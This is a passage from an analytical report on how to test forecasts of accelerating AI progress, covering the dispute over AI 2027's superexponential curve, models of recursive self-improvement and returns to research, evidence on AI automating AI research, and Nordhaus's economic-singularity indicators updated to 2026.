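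Correcting the starting estimate can change a forecast's score considerably. Suppose a forecaster believes that AI makes research 10% faster and predicts that this will rise to 20% within a year. A year later, the best estimate is 12%, but new evidence shows that the original figure should have been 5%. The speed-up grew by 2 of the predicted 10 percentage points if measured from the old starting point, but by 7 if measured from the corrected one. The forecaster should publish both results, using the first to score the original forecast and the second to score the predicted rate of change.

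A percentage of the predicted pace also doesn't show where the result falls in the forecasters' probability distribution. The scenario was a single story set earlier than its authors' median dates, so they would have expected slower progress even if all their beliefs were correct. Whether 65% is a bad result depends on how much probability they gave to progress that slow.

Forecasters outside the project also tended to expect too much of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, which nonetheless argues that they shouldn't revise their views much as a group. Individuals might need to, because people who expected human-level machine intelligence before 2030 also made more aggressive benchmark forecasts. Each forecaster needs a separate record of quantiles, because in a pooled record one person's high predictions can cancel another's low ones and make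 the group look well calibrated.

### The dispute over AI 2027's curve

In June 2025, a computational physicist who writes as titotal published a long criticism of the timelines model behind AI 2027. The criticism was mainly about the model's superexponential curve, in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. The forecasters had given this curve a probability of about 40%. With their central estimates, the 80% time horizon starts at 15 minutes in 2025 and first doubles in 4.5 months.

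If the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, the horizon becomes infinite after 4.5/0.1 = 45 months, whatever its starting value. Someone who tried the model with a starting horizon of 15 nanoseconds still found that the superhuman coder most often arrived in 2026. An exponential with the same doubling time would take more than 13 extra years to make up for the lower start. The 10% and the first doubling time therefore determine the date almost by themselves, yet the original model treated the 10% as exactly known. This doesn't prove the curve wrong, since every hyperbola with a fixed doubling ratio is just as insensitive to its starting value.

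titotal also fitted two superexponential curves to METR's data, each with three adjustable parameters. They matched the data about equally well. By 2030 one had reached infinity, while the other gave a horizon of a few months. A good fit to the past was therefore no reason to prefer the hyperbola, and titotal found the arguments for it weak. One was that going from one-week tasks to one-year tasks requires fewer new skills than going from one hour to one week. titotal doubted this, partly because AI developers have far more examples of short tasks than of long ones to train on.

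Whichever curve it used, the model also added a speed-up from AI doing AI research, which made even its "exponential" version superexponential. titotal checked the speed-up equation by running it backwards and found that it implied research about two thirds faster in 2025 than in 2022. One of the forecasters had put the true figure at 3% to 30%, so this part of the model failed the check. Running an equation backwards takes little effort, and any forecaster can do it before new data arrive.

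In *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, the AI 2027 forecasters dispute most of the criticisms but accept that the model had important limitations and a few errors. With the time-horizon method and Eli Lifland's parameters, correcting the problems that titotal and another critic found moved the median date for a superhuman coder from August 2027 to November 2029. The forecasters still defend publishing the model because they think a flawed model combined with judgment is better than judgment alone.

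That defence is reasonable, and an explicit model did allow an outsider to find the errors. But a correction of 27 months without any new data about AI is larger than many of the differences the model was supposed to resolve. The original forecast should keep its own record of quantiles, and the corrected one (the project has since rebuilt its model) should start a new record on its publication date. Otherwise a forecaster could fix the model after every miss and count only the successes.

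The criticised curve has so far underestimated time horizons. Its central estimates give an 80% horizon of about 2 hours after one year, whereas METR measured about 4 hours for Claude Mythos Preview in March 2026, although on a newer task suite. Overall progress has been slower than AI 2027 predicted, while time horizons have grown faster than its curve. This is a reason not to use the horizon as a proxy for the rest of the scenario. The 4-hour result also doesn't confirm the 10% figure, because a faster exponential would have reached 4 hours too.

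### When to stop counting

A forecaster who checks the score after every result and stops as soon as it looks good will eventually find support for almost anything. If a test has a 5% risk of a false alarm when run once, the risk rises to about 19% for someone who runs it after each of ten equally informative results and stops the first time the test is significant. Critics who stop at the first bad result make the same mistake.

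For example, the earlier hyperbola with q = 3 was ahead of the exponential in February 2026 but failed later that year. A defender who stopped scoring in February could have claimed that the curve had succeeded.

The simplest protection is to announce beforehand when the test will end, for instance after eight quarterly results, and to publish the score then, whatever it is. Interim scores are harmless as long as nobody treats them as final.

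Forecasters who want to be able to stop the test at any time can use a running likelihood ratio instead. Before each result, supporters of two rival curves publish their predicted distributions for it. Afterwards, they divide the probability density one distribution gave the result by the density the other gave, and multiply the running product of earlier ratios by this new one. If one of the forecasts is correct, the chance that the product ever reaches 20 in its rival's favour is at most 1 in 20, however often they check it.

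By this standard, the February 2026 result favored the slow hyperbola over the slow exponential by a factor of about 1.1. It would take nearly 30 such results to reach a factor of 20. The ratio compares only these two curves, and both could be wrong, so the forecaster also has to keep recording the quantiles.

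## How to test the feedback from AI to AI research

Forecasters can test the feedback loop behind a hyperbolic forecast before capabilities visibly depart from it. In this loop, better models do more research, more research makes algorithms more efficient, and more efficient algorithms produce better models. AI companies already have records that bear on each link. Similarly, falling fertility showed that a link behind the 1960 population forecast had broken long before the population fell below the forecast curve.

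AI can speed up AI research without producing a singularity. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, use the term "self-sustaining acceleration" for progress that keeps speeding up without any growth in staff, chips or other outside inputs. Even once machines can design better machines, progress can slow if the difficulty of finding improvements grows faster than AI's ability to find them.

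### When the loop accelerates

Cunningham and colleagues start from a 1995 model of innovation by the economist Charles Jones. It gives the same equation that Whitfill and colleagues used for compute slowdowns, but with total research effort R in place of experimental compute, and S for algorithmic efficiency:

growth rate of S = k·R^λ·S^(−β)

As before, β measures how quickly improvements get harder to find, while λ is below 1 if researchers duplicate one another's work.

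Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. If the compute needed to run a model falls at the same rate as the compute needed to train it, each doubling of S lets the same chips do the work of twice as many AI researchers. R then grows in proportion to S, and the growth rate of S becomes k·S^(λ−β). This rate rises with S only if λ is larger than β, which means the returns to research, r = λ/β, exceed 1. This is the growth law from the start of the report with B = λ − β, so r above 1 produces a hyperbola.

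The condition is easiest to understand when λ = 1. If r = 1, each doubling of efficiency doubles the hours of research needed for the next 1% gain, but it also doubles the number of AI researchers, so a 1% gain still takes the same time. The table shows what happens when r is below or above 1, if the first doubling takes six months.

| r | Hours per 1% gain after S doubles | Successive doublings (months) | Five doublings take |
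|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 2.7 times as many | 6, 8.1, 10.9, 14.6, 19.7 | 59 months |
| 1 | 2 times as many | 6, 6, 6, 6, 6 | 30 months |
| 1.4 | 1.6 times as many | 6, 4.9, 4.0, 3.3, 2.7 | 21 months |

If r is 1.4, infinitely many doublings would fit into 33 months, whereas if r is 0.7, progress keeps slowing after research is fully automated. The speed of any acceleration also depends on λ. If λ is 0.5 and r is 1.4, each doubling takes only 9% less time than the last, and the critical date is 64 months away instead of 33.

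AI doesn't yet do all the research, so the strength of the feedback loop depends on how much efficiency gains increase research effort. If a 1% rise in efficiency increases research effort by m%, the loop's strength is r·m, and growth accelerates without added staff or compute only if r·m exceeds 1. While staff and compute keep growing, a weaker loop multiplies long-run efficiency growth by 1/(1 − r·m). A strength of 0.5, for example, eventually doubles the growth rate but doesn't raise it further. On a chart of capability, that would look like a structural break. The single step up that fits the 2026 data so far is therefore compatible with real feedback below the threshold.

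### How fast algorithms improve

Forecasters can estimate r from two growth rates. If efficiency grows at a steady rate, the growing research effort must exactly offset the growing difficulty, which gives

r = growth of ln S / growth of ln R

Cunningham and colleagues use a 2024 estimate that efficiency triples every year. They assume that research effort also tripled every year, because staff at the leading companies had been growing 2x to 3x a year and the world's AI chips about 3.3x. These rates put r at about 1, which is the threshold.

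Other estimates of efficiency growth lead to very different answers. The table lists the estimates that Cunningham and colleagues review, and its last column shows the r that each implies if research effort triples every year.

| What the estimate covers | Efficiency growth per year | Implied r |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training, small models (2025) | 1.5x | 0.4 |
| Pre-training, frontier scale (2025) | 2.5x | 0.8 |
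| Pre-training (2024) | 3x | 1.0 |
| All stages of development (2025) | 3.5x | 1.1 |
| All stages of development (2026) | 10x | 2.1 |

The estimates disagree partly because some cover only pre-training, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text. Those miss improvements in reinforcement learning and other later stages. Another reason is that analysts usually measure efficiency as the progress that added compute doesn't explain, and since 2024 they have had to guess the compute. Suppose capability improves as if effective compute had grown 15x. An analyst who thinks training compute grew 5x will estimate that efficiency grew 3x, but if compute grew only 2.5x, efficiency grew 6x. Measuring the training needed to reach a fixed target avoids some of this trouble. The training needed to match GPT-2's accuracy in predicting text fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about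 2.5x a year.

The two lowest estimates in the table come from Gundlach and colleagues, who found that many algorithmic improvements help mainly in large training runs. If this is true of algorithms in general, AI researchers working with fixed chips could invent excellent methods and still see little benefit until they got more chips. But companies may have found such methods because they were scaling up and had no reason to look for others. In that case, the historical record is weak evidence of what AI would discover if compute stopped growing.

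### Whether experiments hold research back

Developers test ideas by training models, and extra thinking can't replace all of those runs. In 2024, about 10% of OpenAI's research compute went into final training runs for released models, and the rest went into experiments and other training.

If AI multiplies research labour while experimental compute stays fixed, the gain depends on how well labour can substitute for experiments. The next table assumes that labour initially accounts for a third of research effort, since one estimate put researchers' salaries at about a third of the cost of developing models. L is labour and E is experimental compute, and both start at 1. The three columns use the formulas L/3 + 2E/3, L^(1/3)·E^(2/3) and 1/(1/(3L) + 2/(3E)).

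| Labour multiplied by | Effort if they substitute easily | Effort in between | Effort if they substitute poorly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.33 | 1.26 | 1.20 |
| 10 | 4.0 | 2.2 | 1.4 |
| 1,000 | 334 | 10 | 1.5 |

In the last column, research effort can never exceed 1.5 times its starting level, so the loop dies out whatever r is. In the middle column, effort grows only as the cube root of labour, so r would have to exceed 3 for growth to accelerate.

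The case for a bottleneck rests largely on what companies buy. A company that spends its money efficiently spends most on the inputs that contribute most, and OpenAI spent heavily on experiments. But better algorithms also let the same chips test more ideas. This helps less if ideas need testing near the scale of the largest models and that scale keeps growing. OpenAI also reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for running AI on internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months, so it must have started below 1%. The company evidently thinks AI labour is worth some of the chips it could have used for experiments.

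In 2025, Whitfill and Wu tried to measure directly how well labour and compute substitute for each other, using changes in their relative prices, but the results were inconclusive. In a July 2026 note from METR, Cunningham and Whitfill wrote that they didn't find the evidence for any particular bottleneck overwhelming and couldn't rule out a long, rapid acceleration.

Companies could learn more by giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute. As a cheaper alternative, Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. But the three answers for twice the researchers run only from 1.20 to 1.33 (first row of the table), and no manager can guess that precisely. Asking about ten times the researchers would distinguish the possibilities much better.

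### How long each improvement cycle takes

The equations so far assume that every improvement in AI capability raises research productivity immediately. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) includes a delay between the two. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), from the research organisation Forethought, shows that this delay, which it calls the generation time, determines whether a singularity is possible.

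If each cycle of the feedback loop takes at least three months, at most four fit into a year, and a finite number of finite improvements can't add up to infinity. A hyperbola therefore requires cycles that shrink fast enough for their total length to be finite. Cycles of 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 of a year and so on do this, because they add up to two years. Cycles of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 of a year and so on also shrink towards zero, but their total length grows without limit.

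Growth can still accelerate with a fixed cycle length if each cycle brings a larger percentage gain than the last. The argument therefore counts against a critical date but not against the double exponential.

How long an acceleration lasts may depend on the shortest possible cycle. Suppose the first cycle takes six months, each later cycle is 10% shorter than the one before until cycles reach a minimum of two months, and every cycle improves efficiency by the same percentage. Growth then speeds up for about 41 months before settling into an exponential with three times the initial growth rate. Without the two-month minimum, efficiency would reach infinity after 60 months.

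If the shortest possible feedback cycle lasts days rather than months, AI progress could accelerate for much longer. An AI system can already redesign its scaffold, the software through which it uses tools, in seconds, while better pre-training takes months and a new generation of chipmaking machines can take decades. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* argues that the fastest feedback loops improve only a small part of the system and would soon run out of gains. It proposes that companies report their generation times (how long each cycle takes), especially for pre-training and reinforcement learning. These reports would help test any forecast with a critical date, because if cycles stop getting shorter, the date is no longer justified, even if growth is still speeding up.

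The same argument applies to estimates of r. An r of 1.4 would be evidence of acceleration now, but it wouldn't establish that the acceleration will continue, because returns may change as efficiency rises.

### Share of work, speed of work, speed of progress

Company figures on research automation measure three different things: the share of the work that AI does, how much faster people finish their work with AI, and how much faster algorithms improve as a result. Only the third measures the full feedback loop, in which AI speeds up the research that improves AI.

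The best-known measure of AI's share of AI research is Anthropic's R&D Automation Index, which runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). At AL4, AI "leads", meaning it completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a human supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Raj's *AI is now building AI* explains that at AL3, AI "collaborates" by doing large chunks of the work under close human direction. More than 90% of the work had reached at least AL3, and none had reached AL5. Anthropic derived the ratings from internal records such as Slack messages, so changes in how staff document their work could also move the index.

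Even if AI does a large share of research work, the speed-up can be small because the rest of the work still takes time. If 26% of the work took no time and everything else stayed the same, research would go only 1.35 times as fast. More realistically, AI might do that 26% ten times as fast, another 64% one and a half times as fast, and the last 10% no faster. Research would then go 1.8 times as fast. Anthropic has already met this limit in programming. Claude writes over 80% of the company's merged code, but human review has become the bottleneck, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

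Estimates of the speed-up vary widely. In METR's trial in early 2025, AI tools slowed experienced programmers down. In METR's 2026 survey of technical workers, respondents reported that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive, and Anthropic's staff estimated that Claude Mythos Preview made them roughly 4 times as productive. Lines of code merged per engineer at Anthropic rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026, but lines of code are a poor measure of research.

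Anthropic's conclusion is more cautious than its staff's answers. Its August 2026 Risk Report says research is significantly faster with AI but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). Self-reports are weak evidence for or against a speedup. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, on Anthropic's February report, cites earlier research on how hard it is to get calibrated answers from such surveys. It also warns that research could accelerate substantially before AI automates all of it.

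The most direct evidence on the speed of progress comes from a public contest to train NanoGPT, a small language model, as fast as possible. Over 82 steps, contestants made training 33 times as fast. The Decoder reports that METR estimated people needed about 16 hours for each 1% gain, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour. METR calls this figure very uncertain. It then gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to improve on an already highly optimised record, and so far agents have made only small contributions.

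This fits the common observation that AI agents mostly pick low-hanging fruit. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an agent to a robot that helps with the apple harvest. If the robot can reach only the lower branches, it speeds up the first part of the harvest but cannot help with the rest. The contest could also help to estimate r. If METR measured the human hours per 1% gain early and late in the record, their rate of increase would give β for this one small problem.

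Benchmarks can also exaggerate gains in research ability. Naam found a gap between models' benchmark scores and their performance on OpenAI's real research tasks, and he argues that it is growing. If he is right, each additional benchmark point corresponds to a smaller improvement in research ability than the last.

### How strong the loop is now

Cunningham and colleagues combine the available figures into a rough estimate. They calculate the strength of the loop as

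strength = r × (growth in research effort per ECI point) × 6.5

The 6.5 is the number of ECI points a model gains when effective compute rises by a factor of e, or about 2.72. With r = 1, the loop reaches the threshold if each ECI point raises research effort by about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 is one point above Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would be at the threshold if switching from 4.7 to 4.8 made its research 15% more productive.

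One way to estimate how much each point on the capability score adds to research productivity is to compare Claude Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025, when AI had no clear benefit for engineers. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. If AI now makes research four times as productive, as Anthropic's staff estimated, each point has raised productivity by about 9%, compounded. The strength of the feedback loop is then about 0.56, which isn't yet enough for it to sustain itself.

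That conclusion is sensitive to r. If efficiency grows 10x a year and research effort still triples, r is 2.1 and the strength rises to about 1.2, above the threshold. But the fourfold figure is probably much too high. Cunningham and colleagues say it is very likely an overestimate, and it describes people's own tasks rather than research as a whole. If labour is a third of research effort and compute for experiments doesn't change, quadrupling labour multiplies effort by only 1.6. The strength then falls to 0.19, or 0.39 with the higher r.

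Averaging over 16 points also hides any recent change. If the entire fourfold gain came with the last eight points, each of those added 19%, enough to pass the threshold at r = 1. Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point is rising, because the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. The calibration, which they describe as very rough, is good evidence that nobody has demonstrated a self-sustaining loop, but much weaker evidence that none is close.

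A company could replace much of this guesswork with an experiment that randomly assigns research teams an older or a newer model and compares how much they improve a fixed set of algorithms. If the models were only one point apart, the difference in progress would be too small to measure. If they were ten points apart, teams with the newer model would make 4.7 times as much progress with the loop at the threshold, or 2.4 times as much with a gain of 9% per point.

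### What would count for and against the mechanism

A useful test of the feedback is the ratio of efficiency growth to growth in purchased research inputs, both on a logarithmic scale. Faster improvement in algorithms doesn't support the mechanism by itself, because companies can buy it with more staff and chips. A rising automation index isn't enough by itself either. In the estimate where efficiency and inputs each grow 3x a year, the ratio is 1. If both rise to 5x, the ratio is still 1, because the acceleration was bought with more inputs. If efficiency growth rises to 5x while inputs keep growing 3x, the ratio rises to about 1.5.

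A test of the feedback has to count the chips that run AI researchers as a purchased input. An OpenAI chart reproduced in Willison (2026) shows the median researcher's daily spending on AI rising from almost nothing in February 2026 to about $150 in June and $600 in late August. At METR's rate of $150 an hour, $600 would pay for four hours of human work. Some of what AI adds to research at OpenAI therefore comes from a larger budget, and the feedback is only the part that comes from each dollar buying better research than before.

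A forecaster could commit to a test that applies if the share of research that Claude leads, rated the same way throughout, rises from 26% to at least 75% by August 2028. The forecaster would then compare the ratio in the following year with the ratio in the year before August 2026. Using the following year leaves time for the research to reach new models.

| What happens to the ratio | What it means |
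|---|---|
| Stays flat | Counts against the mechanism: AI does more of the work without making progress faster |
| Rises, then falls back | A temporary spurt, because AI used up the improvements it was good at |
| Rises to a new level and stays there | Real feedback, but too weak to sustain acceleration |
| Keeps rising with each generation of models, even when purchased inputs grow more slowly | Supports self-sustaining acceleration |

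One year of data can rule out the first outcome, but distinguishing the other three takes several generations of models. If the share never reaches 75%, the mechanism remains untested. The efficiency estimates must all use the same method, because switching between published methods could change the estimated annual growth from 1.5x to 10x even if actual growth stayed the same.

A temporary spurt is a serious possibility because AI helps more with some parts of research than others. Suppose a training run has two stages that cost the same, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if that stage became free, the total cost would only halve. Similarly, code that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at most double in speed. The forecaster should therefore record which kinds of algorithm are improving. Gains confined to tasks that a computer can check easily would suggest a spurt, while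 gains in the design of new model architectures would be stronger support for the singularity-style forecast.

The recent speed-up in Anthropic's models is the best candidate so far for a rising ratio. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause. Before counting the speed-up as feedback, a forecaster would also have to subtract the effects of growth in staff, experiments, data and AI labour, and only Anthropic knows most of those figures.

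## What the economy should show if the forecast is right

Most figures on research inside AI companies are private, but governments publish statistics on output, pay and investment. If AI progress accelerates without limit and spreads through the economy, those statistics should eventually show it. Nordhaus's *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2015) sets out the most explicit tests of this kind. A journal published the paper in 2021, but the figures below come from the January 2017 revision, which uses US data up to about 2015 and defines the singularity as the time when economic growth passes 20% a year.

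### Why substitution decides the outcome

Cheap computing doesn't speed up the whole economy by itself, because people also need food, housing and care, which take labour and materials. The effect depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how readily firms replace one input with another when relative prices change. If computing becomes 1% cheaper relative to labour, firms use about σ% more computing per worker. Computing's share of income therefore rises if σ is above 1 and falls if σ is below 1.

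Nordhaus's model has two inputs:

Y = F(A·K, L)

Y is output, K is information capital, A is its quality, and L is labour and everything else. The table shows how output changes as effective capital, A·K, grows while labour stays fixed, assuming capital starts with 40% of income. Capital's later share is in brackets.

| Effective capital multiplied by | Output if σ = 0.8 | Output if σ = 1 | Output if σ = 1.25 |
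|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 times (27%) | 2.5 times (40%) | 2.9 times (51%) |
| 1,000 | 4.9 times (11%) | 16 times (40%) | 51 times (73%) |
| 1 million | 7.1 times (2%) | 251 times (40%) | 16,000 times (91%) |

With σ at 0.8, output can never exceed 7.7 times its starting level, however good computers become. With σ at 1.25, output eventually rises in proportion to effective capital. Since the economy makes capital out of its own output, more output then means more capital, which means more output again. In the limit, the growth rate is

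h + s·c·e^(ht)

where h is the yearly improvement in A, s the share of output that people invest, and c a constant. The growth rate itself rises exponentially, so output follows a double exponential and has no critical date. In Nordhaus's simulation, with σ at 1.25 and h at 10% a year, growth takes off after about 70 years.

Wages rise sharply too. In the bottom right cell of the table, labour receives only 9% of income, but each worker earns about 2,300 times as much as at the start.

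Substitution by consumers has a weaker effect. If people spend a growing share of their money on information goods as these get cheaper, overall growth rises towards the information sector's growth rate but not above it. But across up to 89 categories of US consumption since 1929, those with the fastest price declines slightly lost share, which slowed growth by about 0.1 percentage points a year. Results for information goods were mixed between 1990 and 2012. The relative price of information equipment fell 21% a year and its share of spending rose, while video equipment became 11% cheaper each year and lost share.

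### Six tests of production

Nordhaus then tested whether production showed the pattern that the model predicts for σ above 1.

| What should be seen | What Nordhaus measured | His result |
|---|---|---|
| σ above 1 between capital and labour | 1.19 for 1965–2014, or 0.83 if technology steadily favoured one input | Ambiguous |
| Rising productivity growth | Growth peaked in the 1950s and was 1.0% a year in 2000–2014 | Negative |
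| Rising capital share of income | Up about 0.47 percentage points a year since 2000 | Positive, but 80% only around 2100 |
| Capital growing ever faster relative to output | The ratio fell 0.2% a year in 2000–2012 | Negative |
| Rising share of information capital in all capital | 4.6% in 1960, 9.1% in 1990 and 10.1% in 2012 | Positive, but more than 100 years away |
| Unmeasured gains from computing that appear as productivity in other industries | No broad acceleration in 1987–2014 | Negative |

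(Productivity here means total factor productivity, the part of output growth that added labour and capital don't explain. The information capital figures add up information-processing equipment and intellectual property such as software and research.)

The dates come from extending past trends in a straight line. Nordhaus chose 80% as the target because growth in his simulation passes 20% a year at about that capital share. In an earlier version of the paper, he also checked whether investment goods were getting cheaper relative to wages at an accelerating rate. They weren't, according to Gulf News' *Robot-driven super productivity still a fantasy*. He concluded that "the Singularity is not near".

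That was a fair reading of the economy in 2015, but the straight-line dates assume that capital keeps improving at its old pace, so they are weak evidence about a forecast of acceleration. In the model, the ratio of capital's share to labour's share grows in proportion to effective capital per worker raised to the power (σ − 1)/σ, which is 0.2 when σ is 1.25. For capital's share to rise from 47% to 80%, effective capital per worker must grow roughly 1,900-fold. That takes 66 years if it grows 12% a year, but 11 if it doubles every year.

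The first test has a similar problem. An elasticity estimated from forklifts, spreadsheets and factory robots describes how well those tools replaced people. Someone who thinks AI will do every human task expects σ to be higher in the future, and no estimate for 1965–2014 can refute that.

### The indicators in 2026

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* (2026) reruns three of Nordhaus's tests every month (productivity growth, the capital share and the information capital share) and adds others, for a total of 12 indicators. On 1 July 2026 it rated two as strong evidence of an AI-driven transformation, four as mild and six as neutral. Overall, it found no decisive evidence.

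The two strong ratings don't show acceleration. For each indicator, the lab fits a trend to data up to 2019, then simulates later years as if the trend had gone flat in 2010. A reading above 95% of the simulations counts as strong. The capital share and the share of software and research in business assets both got this rating because they kept rising, as they had since long before modern AI. The method can distinguish a rising series from a flat one, but a test of acceleration has to compare the series with its own earlier trend.

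Productivity growth is the indicator closest to the forecast itself, and it has risen only modestly. According to The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026), output per hour in US business outside farming has grown 2.2% a year since the end of 2019, compared with 1.5% a year between 2007 and 2019. But the average since 1947 is 2.1%, as the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) shows, so growth has returned to normal after a slow decade. Measured from the start of 2023 to the third quarter of 2025, it was 2.7% a year, as Batten, in *U.S. Productivity Jumped in Q3; Unit Labor Costs Fell*, calculated. Over the following year it was 2.1%. (These figures cover labour productivity, which also rises when workers get more equipment. The Stanford lab rates total factor productivity growth as neutral too.)

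The 3.6% in the Tribune's headline is one quarter's growth expressed as an annual rate. Such figures vary widely from quarter to quarter and are later revised. The bureau first estimated growth in the second quarter of 2026 at 1.4%, then raised the estimate to 2.1%.

Labour's share of income has fallen to record lows, which looks much more like Nordhaus's model. The bureau put it at 53.8% for the last quarter of 2025 and 52.8% for the second quarter of 2026 (*Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*). The Tribune gives 53.0% for the third quarter and also calls it a record, which can be right only if the bureau has since revised the second-quarter figure upwards. A labour share of 53.0% leaves 47% for capital and other non-labour income. If that 47% rose by the 0.47 points a year that Nordhaus used, it would reach 80% around 2097, so his projected date has barely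 moved in a decade.

Automation probably doesn't explain the latest drop in labour's share. In the first two quarters of 2026, the Bureau of Labor Statistics recorded hourly pay growing at annual rates of 2.1% and 2.7%, and productivity at 0.8% and 1.4%. Business prices rose much faster, at 5.1% and 7.0%. Labour's share fell mainly because pay didn't keep up with prices. In Nordhaus's model, real pay accelerates while labour's share shrinks, but real hourly pay rose just 1.0% in the year to the third quarter of 2026.

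Information capital has gained share but has not yet surged. The Stanford lab finds that information-processing equipment, after two decades of decline and recovery, is back to the share of business equipment it had in the early 2000s. The lab rates this as mild evidence. Software is also a growing part of the combined stock of software and research.

The lab dropped Nordhaus's other three tests. It considers estimates of σ too hard to keep current and interpret, and it has no regularly updated source for unmeasured productivity. It rejected the capital-output ratio because the ratio could move either way, which Nordhaus's equations support. In the σ = 1.25 column of the earlier table, effective capital per unit of output rises 3.5-fold, then 20-fold, then 62-fold, but never more than about 98-fold. If statisticians don't adjust capital for quality, the ratio eventually falls. A falling ratio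 in 2000–2012 was therefore weaker evidence against a singularity than Nordhaus thought.

He also makes an arithmetic error in his argument about unmeasured productivity. He says consumers' purchases of information technology are about 2.5% of GDP, so underestimating their productivity growth by 10 percentage points a year would put the total off by only 0.025 points. The correct figure is 0.25 points. An error of that size couldn't hide an economic singularity, but it would be more than a third of the difference between the 2.2% growth since 2019 and the 1.5% before it.

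### Why output lags behind capability

An AI system can pass a test on the day of its release, but a company has to change jobs, procedures and often its products before it can use the system for real work. *Is Software Eating the World?* (Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues, 2026) treats these changes as a separate kind of investment that firms must make before AI pays off. AI can therefore get rapidly better and cheaper for years while the division of income between capital and labour hardly changes.

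Even after firms reorganise, the gain may be small if AI does tasks that weren't holding production back. Faster drafting of building plans doesn't produce more houses if builders are waiting for permits. Once permits come faster, a shortage of electricians or concrete may limit construction instead.

National accounts also make these changes harder to interpret. When a hospital rents an AI system through the cloud, statisticians usually record the fee as a running cost of the hospital and the profit as income of the software industry. The hospital's accounts then show no AI capital, even though it uses AI. A few companies also do most of the investing in frontier AI, so a change in the national capital share may reflect their profits rather than the replacement of labour elsewhere. Bontadini and colleagues cite their own forthcoming estimate that software-producing industries, about 6% of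 the nonfarm economy, contributed more than 40% of the recent acceleration in total factor productivity.

There is another delay because a fast-growing sector has little effect on total growth while it is small. Suppose a new AI-run sector accounts for 0.1% of output and doubles every year at constant prices, while everything else grows 2% a year. Total growth in the first six years is 2.1%, 2.2%, 2.4%, 2.7%, 3.4% and 4.8%. It passes 20% in the tenth year. The new sector would grow 16-fold in the first four years, but the change in total growth would be indistinguishable from ordinary quarterly swings and revisions.

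The sector could also keep doubling without noticeably raising overall growth. If its prices halve each year as its output doubles, it stays at about 0.1% of spending and adds only about 0.1 percentage points to growth. Total factor productivity in computer manufacturing grew 11% a year between 1987 and 2000, and 4.5% a year after that, but Nordhaus found no general acceleration in other industries.

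Because of these delays, the absence of an economic boom today is weak evidence against rapid AI progress. But a forecaster who expects growth to follow the path above and pass 20% in 2036 must also expect about 7% in 2033, so growth near 2% that year would refute the forecast. The delays are a weaker defense of Roodman's hyperbola for world output, because by 2019 it already required faster growth than the world had.

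### Which indicators could move first

Bontadini and colleagues propose the price of AI services, adjusted for quality, as a leading indicator. It should fall before firms replace labour, and the response of income shares then gives information about σ:

ln(AI capital income/labour income) = constant + (σ − 1)·ln(wage/price of AI services)

If the price of AI services halves relative to wages, AI's income relative to labour's rises by 19% when the elasticity of substitution between them (σ) is 1.25, and falls by 13% when σ is 0.8. Firms need time to reorganise, so a small early response doesn't prove that σ is low. The comparison is most useful when it covers firms outside the AI industry and counts cloud services as capital.

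Real interest rates could move earlier still. People who expect to be much richer soon have less reason to save, so borrowers have to offer them higher rates. The Stanford lab follows the yield on ten-year inflation-protected US government bonds, which it rated neutral in the first version of its tracker and mild by July. The yield reflects investors' expectations, which can be wrong. Ordinary borrowing to build data centres can also raise it.

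The lab's most specific indicator is the share of a product's price that goes to capital, added up across its supply chain. Suppose that $40 of the price of a $100 device goes to the assembler's owners, $20 to its workers and $40 to a parts supplier, where the owners keep $30 and the workers get $10. Capital's share is then 70%. At 100%, machines would be making machines without any paid labour, which is the loop behind explosive growth. For electronics, this share is flat or slightly falling, which counts against the claim that self-replicating production is already emerging. Because the share is calculated for electronics separately, a rise there would not be hidden by an economy-wide average.

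| Indicator | When it should move | Claim it can count against |
|---|---|---|
| Quality-adjusted price of AI services | Before widespread adoption | AI is rapidly getting cheaper relative to labour |
| AI's share of income outside the AI industry | As firms reorganise | AI and labour substitute easily |
| Capital's share of the electronics supply chain | Before total output accelerates | Machines can soon build machines without labour |
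| Real interest rates | As soon as investors expect a boom | Investors expect a boom |
| Growth of productivity and output | Last | Output will reach a stated growth rate by a stated date |

None of these economic measures can refute a forecast about METR's time horizon. AI's time horizon on software tasks could grow hyperbolically while permits, electricity or the need for human judgment kept economic growth near 2%. A productivity boom could also come from firms adopting the AI of 2026, with no further acceleration in capability. A forecaster who predicts an explosion in both capability and output should therefore give each its own date and state how long the second may lag behind the first.

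## How to revise the model, and when to give it up

A surprising result rarely shows which part of a model was wrong. If the time horizon is far below a hyperbola's prediction, the cause could be a faulty measurement, a poor estimate of the doubling time, the wrong curve or a feedback loop that doesn't exist. It makes sense to try the explanation that changes the model least first, because it discards the least of what earlier data supported. But a forecaster who only ever makes the smallest change will never give up the model, so every revision should also come with a new prediction that could fail.

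### Revisions that predict and revisions that only absorb

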